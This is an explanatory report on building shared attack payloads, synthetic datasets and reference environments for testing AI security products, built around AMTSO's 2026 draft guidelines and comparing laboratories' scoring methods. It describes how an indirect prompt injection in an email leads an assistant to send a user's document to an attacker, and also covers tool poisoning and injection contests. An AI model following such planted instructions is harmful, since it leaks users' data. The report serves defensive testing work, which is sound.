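# Shared attack payloads, synthetic datasets and reference environments for testing AI security products

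## What AI security products do and who tests them

AI security products are filters, gateways and agent controls that companies sell to detect or stop attacks on AI models, applications that use them and AI agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools such as email, files, databases or a browser. Several kinds of tester (the person or organisation that runs an evaluation and reports the result) now measure how well these products work. Each tester writes its own attacks, invents its own data and builds its own test set-up, so readers can rarely compare published scores.

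A shared set of test materials with three parts might help. An attack corpus is a collection of payloads with labels and metadata. A payload is the attack content that one test case delivers. A synthetic dataset holds invented records, documents and harmless requests that stand in for real ones. A reference environment is a fixed, contained set-up of model, agent, tools and data in which any tester can run the same cases. In June 2026, the draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) raised the question of publishing all three. AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is an industry body that has issued guidance on testing security software since 2008.

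### An attack on an email assistant

For example, an assistant might be able to summarise its user's email and send messages. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail, the assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of twelve messages. The model receives that text together with the user's request.

One of the twelve comes from an attacker. Part of it is written for the assistant rather than the human reader, and poses as an instruction to find a certain document in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. The attacker may hide that part in invisible text or an HTML comment, or leave it visible and word it like a routine office procedure. The model receives everything as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which words are the user's instructions and which are only content to process. If the model follows the attacker's text, the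 assistant calls its send function to email the document out, and the user may still see an ordinary summary.

This is a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because the text arrives in content that the system reads. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the assistant.

A security product can step in at five points along the way.

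| Point | What passes there in the email case | What a product could do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request for a summary | Nothing useful, since the request is honest |
| Retrieved content | The twelve messages, the attacker's among them | Remove or flag the attacker's text before the model receives it |
| Tool registration | The mail tool's name, description and permissions, at the moment someone connects it to the assistant | Flag a malicious description or needlessly wide permissions; here the tool itself is honest |
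| Tool call | The command to send a message, with recipient and contents | Block the command or ask the user to confirm it |
| Output | The finished summary | Redact a secret in the summary; too late for a message that has already gone |

The check at the tool call does not need to recognise the injection. A message to an unknown address during a task that only requires reading is suspicious whatever caused it. AMTSO gives a product credit for blocking the dangerous outbound call even if the injected text got past it earlier. An alert raised after the data has reached an outside address does not count as prevention.

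AMTSO sorts attacks into five groups by how the malicious influence reaches the agent and where the harm happens. In order of relevance, they are: direct input from a user, indirect content, the supply chain of tools and extensions, outbound actions, and memory or messages between agents. One attack can belong to several groups. The email case, for example, starts as indirect content and ends as an outbound action. If the attacker's text had told the assistant to save a note for itself that would take effect the following week, it would have been a memory attack as well.

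### Kinds of product

The simplest product is a text classifier, which judges whether a piece of text is an attack and often returns a score. Developers can place one wherever text passes, but on its own it has no information about what the agent does next. A gateway sits on the network path between an application and the model or tools it uses, so it can inspect and block traffic in both directions. It can't inspect anything that doesn't cross that path, such as a file the agent opens on the user's disk. An in-agent control is a library or hook inside the agent's software, where it can stop a tool call before it runs. An endpoint or browser component runs on the user's computer, much as antivirus software does.

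Some products fit more than one type. Bitdefender's AI Guardian, for instance, runs as a background service on a Mac but connects to particular agents through dedicated integrations, according to FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (2026). It compares each attempted action with a policy of permitted tools, files and actions, and returns a verdict of allow, flag or block before the action proceeds. This is the vendor's description of a free beta, not a test result. Large platform companies also build their own controls. Microsoft's Guardian Agents monitor other agents and restrict their access when they behave riskily, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026).

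The right security controls also depend on the type of agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, attributes this in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) to the large architectural differences between conversational assistants, browsing agents and coding agents. A shared payload set containing only emails would therefore be of little use to the buyer of a product that guards coding agents.

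Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* summarises interim advice from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre says organisations should first understand the safeguards built into a model, then add others wherever they could not tolerate the consequences of a failure. Testers therefore need to separate the model's contribution from the product's. When the model declines an attacker's instruction without any action by the product, testers call it a model refusal. AMTSO wants testers to report model refusals but not to credit the product for them.

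### Who runs the tests

Commercial laboratories test products and publish the results for buyers. One of them, SecureIQLab, published a test plan in March 2026, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), designed to comply with AMTSO's existing protocol for testing anti-malware software. AMTSO's calendar entry of the same title (2026) lists the test under "Gateway/Firewall", with a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July. Under the protocol, a laboratory gives public notice of a test, the notice and the report each go through a round of commentary, and AMTSO issues a compliance report. The protocol governs how laboratories treat the vendors they test but does not provide a common set of attacks, and SecureIQLab states that it alone is responsible for its plan's contents.

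Academic groups mostly publish benchmarks, often with the code to run them. The benchmarks usually test models, agents or experimental defences, and only sometimes commercial products.

Government institutes also take part, though they don't always do the testing themselves. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the sponsors of a contest in early 2026 in which participants tried indirect prompt injections. The security company Gray Swan ran it with a prize pool of $40,000, and the other sponsors were OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. Such a contest can produce new attacks, but it doesn't score a security product unless the organisers make participants attack a system protected by one.

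Vendors test their own products and also quote other people's figures when they launch them. At the launch of AI Guardian, Bitdefender cited independent research on 20 leading agents and more than 1,300 tool-poisoning attempts, in which the attacker plants instructions in a tool that the agent uses. According to FutureFive, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal) was 36.5%, and the rate for one model was 72.8%. These figures are a good reason to worry about agents, but they don't measure how well AI Guardian protects them. To measure that, someone would have to run the same attempts with and without the product.

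Security consultancies also test AI systems, but clients hire them to find holes in the clients' own systems, not to compare security products. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits such consultancies, has launched a standard for companies that test AI systems. The accreditation concerns the competence of the firm doing the testing.

### One test case, three shared parts

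The email case shows what each part of a shared set would contribute.

The payload is the attacker's message. In AMTSO's scheme, its metadata would record how the attack arrives (indirect content), what it targets (a user's account), what harm it does (data exposure), how severe that harm is, and which capabilities the agent needs for the attack to work (reading mail and sending messages). A tester could then select only the attacks that expose data.

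The synthetic dataset supplies everything else in the mailbox: an invented user, her contacts, the eleven harmless messages and the document the attacker wants. The document contains a canary value, a unique fake secret whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. The dataset also needs harmless tasks that look a little like the attack. If the user herself asks the assistant to send that document to her accountant and the product blocks the message, the product has mistaken legitimate activity for an attack, which is called a false positive. AMTSO asks testers to run such cases alongside the attacks and report them separately, because otherwise a product that blocked every outgoing message would look excellent.

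The reference environment fixes the model and its version, the agent, the mail tool with its permissions, and a mail server under the tester's control. The tester also owns the outside address in the payload, so the stolen document reaches nobody else. Software called the harness delivers the test cases, resets the environment between them and records what happened.

A test then goes roughly as follows. The harness restores the mailbox and clears the agent's memory. The tester first does baseline runs with the security product absent or disabled, running the harmless request to check that the summary comes back and then the attack to check that the canary value reaches the outside address. If the attack fails in the baseline, the tester can't fairly count it as a miss by the product. The tester then switches the product on and repeats both jobs several times, since a model may respond differently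 to the same text each time. AMTSO suggests another baseline at the end, in case the model's supplier has changed the model during the test.

What the harness recorded decides how the tester classes each attack run:

- *Prevented*: the product stopped or seriously disrupted the harm.
- *Detected but not prevented*: the product raised an alert, yet the message went out.
- *Model refusal*: the model declined on its own.
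- *Model recognition*: the model remarked that something looked suspicious, but neither the model nor the product stopped the action.
- *Missed*: the message went out and the product did not react.
- *Inconclusive*: the evidence is too thin or contradictory to tell.

The three parts depend on one another. If two testers share only the payload, the second tester's mailbox may not contain the document the attack tries to steal. If they also share the mailbox but use different models, the first tester's model may follow the attacker's text while the second's refuses it, so the second tester learns nothing about the product. A text classifier is the exception, because a tester can feed it payloads and harmless messages directly, without running an agent. But AMTSO holds that products should score alike when they protect the user equally well, whatever their design, and a tester needs an agent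 that makes tool calls to compare a classifier with a tool-call control on those terms.

### How AMTSO came to the question

AMTSO developed its guidance on these matters recently and quickly. In its newsletter of 12 March 2026, AMTSO (2026) announced an online discussion of what it called the growing crisis in AI agent security. It also reported that a separate group, which works on sandboxes (isolated systems for running suspicious files), was considering proposals to build benchmarking samples. Common test material was therefore already under discussion within the organisation, though for a different class of product.

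Vendors and test laboratories joined the AI Security Working Group's launch call in the first week of May 2026. The group planned to produce initial guidance as soon as possible and to contribute to "tool creation already under way", but AMTSO's newsletter of 8 May 2026 has no further detail on this. The group's draft, version 0.1, is dated 18 June and names fourteen contributors from companies such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. AMTSO invited comments from members and the public until 20 July, with formal adoption to follow after any changes, according to its newsletter of 19 June 2026.

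The draft is a set of instructions for testers and includes no payloads or data. Some of the instructions would also apply to anyone building a shared set. Under these, testers should avoid a corpus that suits only one vendor's architecture, one model or one type of injection, and they should not use real customer records or live accounts. They should also disclose where their cases came from, keep the raw prompts and logs long enough for vendors to dispute a result, and responsibly handle details that would help an attacker. The group excluded both attacks on a model's training and a model's resistance to manipulation as a property in its own right.

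The document ends with a list of seven limitations and areas for future work. Most concern the instability of the subject. For example, results may not carry over from one model to another, and attacks that spread between agents need more pilot testing before anyone can score them. Under "Benchmark data sets", the group gave itself the task of considering whether standardised payloads, synthetic data sets and reference environments "can be published safely". It did not define "safely" or name an owner or date for the task.

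AMTSO's newsletter of 17 July 2026, sent three days before comments closed, announced that the feedback would be discussed at an online meeting the following week. It did not mention shared data sets. AMTSO's *Documents* page says the guidelines were adopted and published on 2 September 2026, and lists no benchmark data set beside them. The open item can be attributed with confidence only to the June draft, since the group had about six weeks between the end of comments and adoption to reword or drop it. That draft lists the three kinds of material in a single line, although they are not equally risky to release. A payload that still works against agents in daily use could hurt people, while an invented mailbox could hardly do so.

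## Why two testers' numbers differ and what a shared set could fix

Two testers who use different attacks, data and models can expect different scores for the same product. Their scores can also differ because of the product's settings, the scoring rule and chance. A shared set would give them the same attacks, data and model, but they would still have to agree on settings and scoring.

### How current tests differ

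SecureIQLab's March 2026 plan lists 18 products the laboratory considered testing, including Google's Model Armor and Cloudflare's Firewall for AI. Vendors have also compared their own products with their rivals'. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues at Beijing Caizhi Tech tested the company's DKnownAI Guard alongside products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. In *GATE AI* (2026), Goehausen and Sousa compared the scores of Constellation Network's detector, Gate, with scores others had published for rival products.

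| | SecureIQLab | Li and colleagues | Goehausen and Sousa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 24 scenarios; number of payloads not stated | 852 items from eight public datasets | Items from 16 public datasets (12,111 in all, including harmless ones) |
| Harmless material | Eight scenarios | 166 items from the same eight datasets, relabelled | Items from the same collection, two datasets being entirely harmless |
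| Model behind the product | At least one, not named | None | None |
| Product settings | Vendor's recommended defaults | A separate blocking rule for each product | One threshold for Gate; rivals' settings often unknown |
| Scoring | 100, 75, 25 or 0 for each attack | Blocked or allowed | Mainly F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct |

The choice of attacks alone can change a score substantially. Goehausen and Sousa collected other researchers' results for Lakera Guard, including one group's F1 scores of 69.3% on attacks that hijack the model's goal and 96.2% on attempts to extract its hidden instructions. A tester who used only one of those datasets would have judged the product mediocre or excellent depending on which one it was.

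Testers disagree about what belongs in a test. Eight of SecureIQLab's attack scenarios cover what goes into the model, thirteen what comes out and three the documents it retrieves. Besides prompt injection, they include floods of requests, made-up academic citations and database commands that could destroy data, but AMTSO's June draft leaves out attacks that overload AI infrastructure. SecureIQLab excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to agents. One of its scenarios covers unsafe plugin actions, but a buyer will learn little from SecureIQLab's results about products built to guard tool calls.

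In March 2026, the security-testing company NSS Labs published a white paper on testing guardrails, a common name for filters around a model. According to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026), NSS Labs recommends testing three areas: threats in the input, data leaving through the output, and safeguards for agents. It also argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, though IT Brief UK reports no scores for named products. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the work, and all three sell guardrails, which is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat any tests based on the framework.

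Testers' harmless material varies as much as their attacks. Li and colleagues drew 1,018 items at random from eight datasets in which every item was labelled harmful. They reviewed each one and decided that 166 posed no real threat. Such borderline items are harder to judge than everyday requests, as they acknowledge, and even DKnownAI Guard blocked nearly 10% of them. SecureIQLab instead plans to use business material that happens to resemble an attack, such as an invoice number that looks like a password. A false-positive rate from one of these tests therefore can't be used to predict the rate in the other.

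Both vendors measured how products classify pieces of text, and neither ran an agent, so their results don't show whether a product would stop a harmful tool call. SecureIQLab will place each product between an application and a model, but it doesn't name the model. AMTSO wants testers to report the model, its version if they know it, its safety settings and how much randomness they allow in its answers.

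Product settings affect test results and are easy to overlook. A detector usually gives each text a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be before the product blocks the text. Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate on the same data at two thresholds. At the one set to hold false positives to 1%, it caught 95.4% of attacks. At the other, it caught 98.9% but wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless items.

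Li and colleagues used a different blocking rule for each product. They counted any Azure result above zero severity as a block, but counted a Lakera result only when Lakera Guard was highly confident. With a looser rule, Lakera Guard might have caught more attacks, but it would probably also have produced more false positives. DKnownAI Guard blocked 822 of the 852 harmful items and Lakera Guard blocked 812, so the choice of rule could have affected which came first.

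Gate also did well in its makers' comparison, ranking first on eight of the 15 datasets for which rivals had published scores. But Goehausen and Sousa trained it on four fifths of the collection and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every item. Gate was therefore trained on material much like the test data, which may not be true of its rivals.

SecureIQLab has no product of its own in its test, but another laboratory would struggle to repeat it. The test plan doesn't give the number of payloads in each scenario, and SecureIQLab asks readers to contact it for scenario details. In a press release about its testing platform, SecureIQLab (2026) said that AI agents generate and execute scenarios in real time because fixed scripts would be out of date before the results came out. In the plan, however, it promises predefined test cases. If the attacks do change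 during the test, SecureIQLab will have to record each one and replay it against every product so that all the products face the same attacks.

SecureIQLab planned to start testing on 18 May, take disputes from 22 June and publish on 20 July. It aimed to have results for the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, according to its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026). It is unclear whether the results have appeared.

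The laboratory has, however, included some prompt injection in a separate published test of 12 cloud services that protect web applications. According to SecureIQLab, every product faced the same 1,608 attack payloads and 1,487 harmless requests across the whole test. On prompt injection, nine products scored 100% and the lowest scored 35%. The nine may all be excellent, or the attacks may have been too easy to reveal differences between them. The average overall score was 86.8%, up from 74.5% in the previous edition. The two editions covered different groups of vendors, so even one laboratory's averages can't always show whether products have improved.

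### How the scoring rule changes the result

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without a usable log, 25% for one it logs but allows, and nothing for one it neither blocks nor logs. It deducts marks for silent blocking because a security team can't investigate an attack that left no record. The scale has no category for attacks that the model itself refuses. A tester who looks only at the outcome can't tell a refusal from silent blocking, because in both cases the attack fails and the product logs nothing.

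Under AMTSO's outcome classes, by contrast, refusals earn the product nothing, and detection and prevention stay separate instead of sharing one number.

For example, suppose that a tester runs 200 attacks. The product blocks and logs 100. The model refuses another 40, and the product logs nothing. The product logs 30 more but allows them, and misses the remaining 30. Here are four ways to turn those results into a score:

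| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SecureIQLab's scale, with refusals as unlogged prevention | (100 × 1 + 40 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25) ÷ 200 | 68.75% |
| Every failed attack counts in the product's favour | (100 + 40) ÷ 200 | 70% |
| Only the product's own blocks count | 100 ÷ 200 | 50% |
| Only the product's own blocks count, and refusals leave the total | 100 ÷ 160 | 62.5% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 20 points, although the product did the same thing each time. AMTSO's rule on credit excludes the 70% figure, but its draft does not specify whether refusals should stay in the total, so a tester could follow the draft and report either 50% or 62.5%. SecureIQLab's scale would give 53.75% if refusals earned no credit, because the 30 logged attacks still add 3.75 points.

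Removing refusals from the total assumes that the product would have done as well on the refused attacks as it did on the others. That may not hold, because models probably refuse the most blatant attacks most often, and those may also be easy for a product to handle.

Refusals also affect the scores of some kinds of product more than others. A filter in front of the model can get full credit for blocking an attack that the model would have refused anyway. A control on tool calls can't, because a model that refuses makes no tool call. If testers count refusals in the total but give no credit for them, the tool-call control scores lower even when the user was equally safe. If they leave refusals out of the total, the tool-call control is scored only on attacks the model didn't refuse, while the filter still gets credit for the easy ones.

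Testers can avoid most of this by using only attacks that the model reliably follows in the baseline runs. A shared environment with a fixed model would let them apply that check the same way. Some refusals would remain because models don't behave identically each time, but testers would have far fewer to argue about.

Two testers' scores can also differ because they weight results differently. SecureIQLab intends to weight its results by risk and relevance to businesses, but its plan does not give the weights. AMTSO's draft allows testers to count all scenarios equally for now. A product that stops many minor attacks but misses a few severe ones would score better under equal weights than under risk-based ones. Testers could solve this by publishing the outcome of each case, so that anyone could recalculate the score with different weights.

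### Sampling error and repeated runs

Suppose a product blocks 180 of 200 attacks, or 90%. If the attacks are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or plus or minus 4 points. Another 200 attacks of the same kind could easily give 87% or 93%.

If two products are tested on different sets of 200 attacks and each scores around 90%, their scores need to differ by about 6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Testers can detect smaller gaps by giving both products the same attacks, because they can then look only at the attacks that one product stopped and the other missed.

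In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DKnownAI Guard missed 30 harmful items and Lakera Guard missed 40. If Lakera Guard missed the same 30 and ten more, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it could easily be chance if the two products missed entirely different items. Li and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't tell which items each product missed. On the harmless items, DKnownAI Guard got 150 of 166 right and AWS's product got 149, which is effectively a tie.

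Goehausen and Sousa account for chance more carefully. They calculate a 95% interval around each of Gate's scores, and when a rival's published score falls inside the interval, they treat the difference as noise.

Results can also vary between runs of the same attack, which adds to the uncertainty. The security company Pangea ran a month-long contest in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts to get past AI guardrails. Pangea found that an attack that failed could later succeed with identical content, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. AMTSO asks testers to report the spread of outcomes over repeated runs rather than a single pass or fail.

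But five runs of one payload are not worth as much as five different payloads. Wording that gets past a product once will often get past it again, so the runs aren't independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases:

effective cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per payload and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same payload, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 40 payloads, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 67 independent cases, and the margin around 90% grows from 4 points to 7. If the runs always agree, the tester has only 40 independent cases and a margin of about 9 points. Lightly reworded copies of one attack cause the same problem, so a large corpus may hold much less information than the same number of distinct attacks.

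A tester can still use repeated runs to measure how reliably a product stops those particular payloads, but needs more payloads to find out how it would handle other attacks of the same kind.

### Measuring the difference between testers

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, use the same method on identical items. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

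reproducibility variance = between-tester variance + within-tester variance

A laboratory working alone can estimate only the within-tester part of the variation. It may run a test ten times and get almost the same score each time, yet its scores may still be 15 points away from those of another laboratory with equally consistent results.

To measure how much of the difference comes from the testers, an organiser could send several laboratories the same product versions, settings, payloads, data and environment. Each laboratory would run the full set three times, reset everything between runs, and submit its scores before seeing anyone else's. The trial should use products that miss some attacks, because the organiser can't learn much about the laboratories if every product scores 100%.

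For example, suppose eight laboratories each test one product three times. Within a laboratory, scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. The eight laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. Run-to-run noise contributes 3² ÷ 3 = 3 to the variance of those averages, so the between-tester variance is 5² − 3 = 22. Adding the within-tester variance of 9 gives a reproducibility variance of 31, or a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

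ISO 5725 multiplies that standard deviation by 2.8 to get the difference that two single results from different laboratories should exceed only about one time in 20. That difference is about 16 points in this example, compared with about 8 points for two runs in the same laboratory. A buyer who saw one product score 85% in one laboratory's report and another score 75% in a second laboratory's would have no good reason to prefer the first.

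To find out what causes the disagreement, the organiser could also have the laboratories test the products first with their own materials, then with shared payloads, and finally with all three shared parts. The change in between-tester variance at each step would show how much each kind of sharing helps. The organiser could also ask every laboratory to classify the same recorded runs as prevented, detected, refused or missed, since any disagreement about identical runs would have to come from the scoring.

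The hard part may be finding enough laboratories to estimate how much their averages vary. If scores are roughly normal, the 95% range for the true spread of laboratory averages runs from about two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate with eight laboratories. With four, it runs from a little over half the estimate to almost four times the estimate. Only a few test laboratories contributed to AMTSO's draft, so the organiser would probably also need universities or government institutes.

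### The joint exercise by government institutes

Government bodies have jointly tested AI agents, though they tested models, not security products. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part with bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, this was the group's third exercise, after others in November 2024 and February 2025, and its main purpose was to study testing methods. The earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could have a large effect on results.

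Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models acting as agents on about 1,500 tasks with 1,200 tools in nine languages. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and several countries translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. One model handled at most about 57% of tasks safely in any language, and the other at most about 35%.

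Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. One disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the people, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such models can't yet reliably replace human evaluators for this work.

Disagreement on that scale could easily hide the difference between two security products. If a judge model wrongly passed 23 runs in every 100, the safety score would be 23 points too high. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out in the total, but a vendor would still have good grounds to dispute an individual result. Two laboratories with identical payloads and logs could publish different scores just because they chose different judge models.

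Testers can avoid this problem when an attack leaves evidence that needs no interpretation. For example, if the canary value reached the tester's outside address, the data leaked. AMTSO recommends this kind of observable evidence over a vendor's own claims. Some harms, such as subtly misleading advice from an agent, leave no such trace, so testers will still need people to assess them, or a judge model whose error rate they have measured.

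The British-led part of the exercise tested models' hacking ability. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 (which controls the randomness of a model's output) and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. Each institute then varied the settings. A higher temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

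The virtual machines in the shared set-up had bugs, which the models ran into on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the bugs may have lowered the success rates. UK AISI doesn't report how much the institutes' scores differed under the common settings, so the exercise gives no estimate of the variance between testers, which a trial of security products would measure. It does show that institutes in several countries can share the work of building, translating and running one set of agent tests.

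### Arguments for and against a shared set

The main argument for a shared set is that it would let readers separate differences between products from differences between testers. If one laboratory gives product A 90% and another gives product B 75%, the gap could come from any of the causes above. Most of those causes would disappear if both laboratories used the same payloads, data and environment, with agreed settings and scoring. An inter-laboratory trial would measure the remaining differences between testers, and readers could ignore gaps smaller than that.

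A shared set would also make tests easier to repeat. Building a realistic agent environment takes a lot of work, and a university group checking one surprising result would have to redo it. Li and colleagues name the eight datasets they used but don't list the 1,018 items they drew, so another tester could only approximate their test. With a shared set, they could have named the version they used, and anyone could have rerun the test.

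Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* reports that 83% of the defences claimed for AI agents are not publicly verifiable. Adversa AI is a security vendor and the figure comes from its own rating system, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Goehausen and Sousa point out that Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% came from its own benchmark, with settings adjusted for each customer. Other published tests of Lakera found 0.7% on one dataset and 29.5% on another, though the makers of a competing system produced the higher figure. A shared set of harmless tasks, run with fixed settings, would make it much easier for buyers to find out what rate to expect.

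The best argument against a shared set is that people who build their tests independently find different failures. CNews' *Itglobal.com расширяет испытания ИИ-файрвола для защиты корпоративных данных и ИИ-агентов* (2026) describes a similar result from the Russian company Itglobal.com's tests of its own AI firewall. In one series, the firewall blocked all 110 simulated attacks and let through all 100 ordinary requests, but the team found more limitations when it added further scenarios. Blocking 110 attacks in a row is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.7%, and even that limit doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody had thought to include.

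Gate had a similar weakness. It scored above 90% on most of the public datasets, but its F1 score was only 74.6% on ILION-Bench, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure. Without that dataset, Goehausen and Sousa would have got better results and missed the problem.

These examples show different material revealing different failures, but they don't prove that independent testers would produce such differences more often than one careful team. A study to test this would have several teams build attack corpora separately, run every corpus against the same products, and count the failures that only one corpus revealed. If nearly every corpus revealed the same failures, the argument for many separate test sets would be much weaker.

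A shared set could also narrow what everyone tests. Goehausen and Sousa list several gaps in their 16 datasets, including attacks hidden in images, attacks stored in an agent's memory to take effect later, and attackers who adjust to the product's behaviour. If every laboratory used those datasets, their tests would all have the same gaps. Vendors would also have an incentive to improve their products on the published cases and neglect the rest.

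A shared mistake is harder to notice than a mistake by one laboratory. If the common environment contains a bug that makes some attacks fail, every laboratory will get the same wrong score, and their agreement will make the score look correct. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, which is how closely results agree, from trueness, which is how close they are to the correct value. A shared set can improve the precision of AI security tests without improving their trueness.

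For these reasons, testers should use the shared set alongside their own attacks and report the two scores separately. The shared score would then serve as a check on the laboratory. If two laboratories agree on the shared set but disagree on their own attacks, the attacks probably explain the difference, and a buyer can learn from both results. If the laboratories disagree on the shared set by more than the trial suggests they should, they should look for a difference in settings, scoring or equipment before anyone compares their other results.

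## Building and checking the attack payloads

When laboratories share a corpus, a faulty payload distorts all their results. The people who build the corpus therefore have to check each payload before adding it, and again whenever the model or agent changes. They need to define the threats, collect payloads, remove near-duplicates, label the rest, confirm that each attack works, and number the version they publish.

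### Defining the threat

Builders should start from what products claim to do. AMTSO wants testers to treat a product for consumers' browser agents differently from one that monitors a company's database agents. It also tells them not to penalise a product for missing attacks hidden in images if its vendor never claimed to inspect images. A shared corpus serves many kinds of product, so its builders can't design it around one set of claims. They can record what each attack needs and let each tester select the payloads that match a product's claims. If a product's misses cluster in one category, the tester should check whether the vendor claimed to cover it.

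Builders also have to decide what counts as an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a completed report to some address. That sentence is only content if the user wants a summary of the document, but it is a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The corpus therefore has to store the user's task with every payload.

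It is harder to decide whether a text is a prompt injection when the attacker has a part in the task. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule based on what the writer has the authority to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe her own qualifications, so an exaggerated résumé isn't a prompt injection. If the résumé claims that the personnel department has already approved her, it is a prompt injection, because she has no authority to grant that approval. Someone with no part in the task has no such authority, so any malicious instruction they write is a prompt injection.

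Without a rule like this, a corpus would fill up with ordinary false information, which a security product is unlikely to recognise. Builders can check for this problem by having two people label the same sample separately. If they often disagree about whether a case is an attack, the definition needs revising.

### Collecting payloads

Payloads can come from testers, vendors, published research, competitions or software that generates them. Each source has a typical weakness that builders can check for.

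| Source | Main advantage | Typical weakness | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Attacks fit the test environment and can fill known gaps | They reflect one team's habits | Products score very differently on attacks from elsewhere |
| Vendors | May include attacks on real customers | The supplier's product probably stops them already | The supplier scores far higher on its own attacks than on the rest |
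| Published research | Documented and easy to reuse | Vendors may have trained on it, and old attacks stop working | Near-perfect scores, or attacks that fail in the baseline |
| Competitions | Many people with different ideas | One narrow goal, and much copying of whatever works | Large groups of similar texts |
| Generation | Cheap, and builders can request missing types | Many attacks fail, and some aren't really attacks | Low success in the baseline and disputes over labels |

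AMTSO accepts payloads from vendors but wants testers to avoid relying too heavily on any one vendor's and, where possible, to report how many came from each source. Suppose a vendor supplies a fifth of the payloads, and its product stops all of those but only 80% of the others. Its overall score is 84%, so contributing raised it by four points. Testers can reveal this effect by recalculating each vendor's score without its own payloads.

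*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection, which comes from a contest that researchers at Microsoft ran between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants wrote an email that had to make a simulated assistant send a specified word to a specified address. At the hardest level, the assistant had to send a figure from another message instead. Entrants knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts. About 29,000 of those texts made the assistant call its sending tool, and about 3,000 also got past the defences.

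The 29,000 are more useful for a shared corpus than the 3,000. In the contest's first phase, about 19% of the attempts that a defence caught triggered the sending tool, compared with 4% of the uncaught ones. Entrants apparently weakened their attacks when they disguised them. A corpus of only the evasive attacks would leave out most of the ones that work, and would put products that resemble the contest's defences at an unfair disadvantage.

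Defences also differed widely in how many of the contest attacks they caught. When Abdelnabi's team reran the first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, two versions of a text classifier caught 60% and 68% of them, while a judge model caught 99.4%. Many of the attacks read like ordinary office email, which may explain why the classifiers missed so many.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) also gathered attacks through a competition for *Breaking Agent Backbones*, but kept far fewer of them. Their benchmark, b3, measures how well the model inside an agent resists attack. They built ten mock applications, including a travel planner and a legal assistant, and froze each one at the moment the model receives the attack. Each of 947 players attacked one of seven models and received a score from 0 to 100 for every attempt. The players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 scored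 above 75.

The b3 team then ran every successful attack against all seven models and ranked the attacks by average score. They kept the best seven for each application at each of three levels of defence, for a total of 210. This removed attacks that had succeeded by luck or against only one model. The 210 averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the team released.

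Bazinska's team used the 210 attacks to test 34 models. Most models resisted the attacks better with reasoning turned on, and larger models weren't consistently safer. The choice of attacks affected the ranking of models more than the choice of applications did. In one check, a model rewrote the attacks for new applications and then rewrote them again for the original ones. Ranking the tested models on these twice-rewritten attacks gave a correlation of only 0.57 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Builders who have a model reword their payloads should therefore validate the reworded versions as new payloads.

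Most of the b3 team worked at Lakera, whose Lakera Guard is one of the products testers compare. If a shared set included the attacks the team withheld, Lakera would have seen part of the test in advance.

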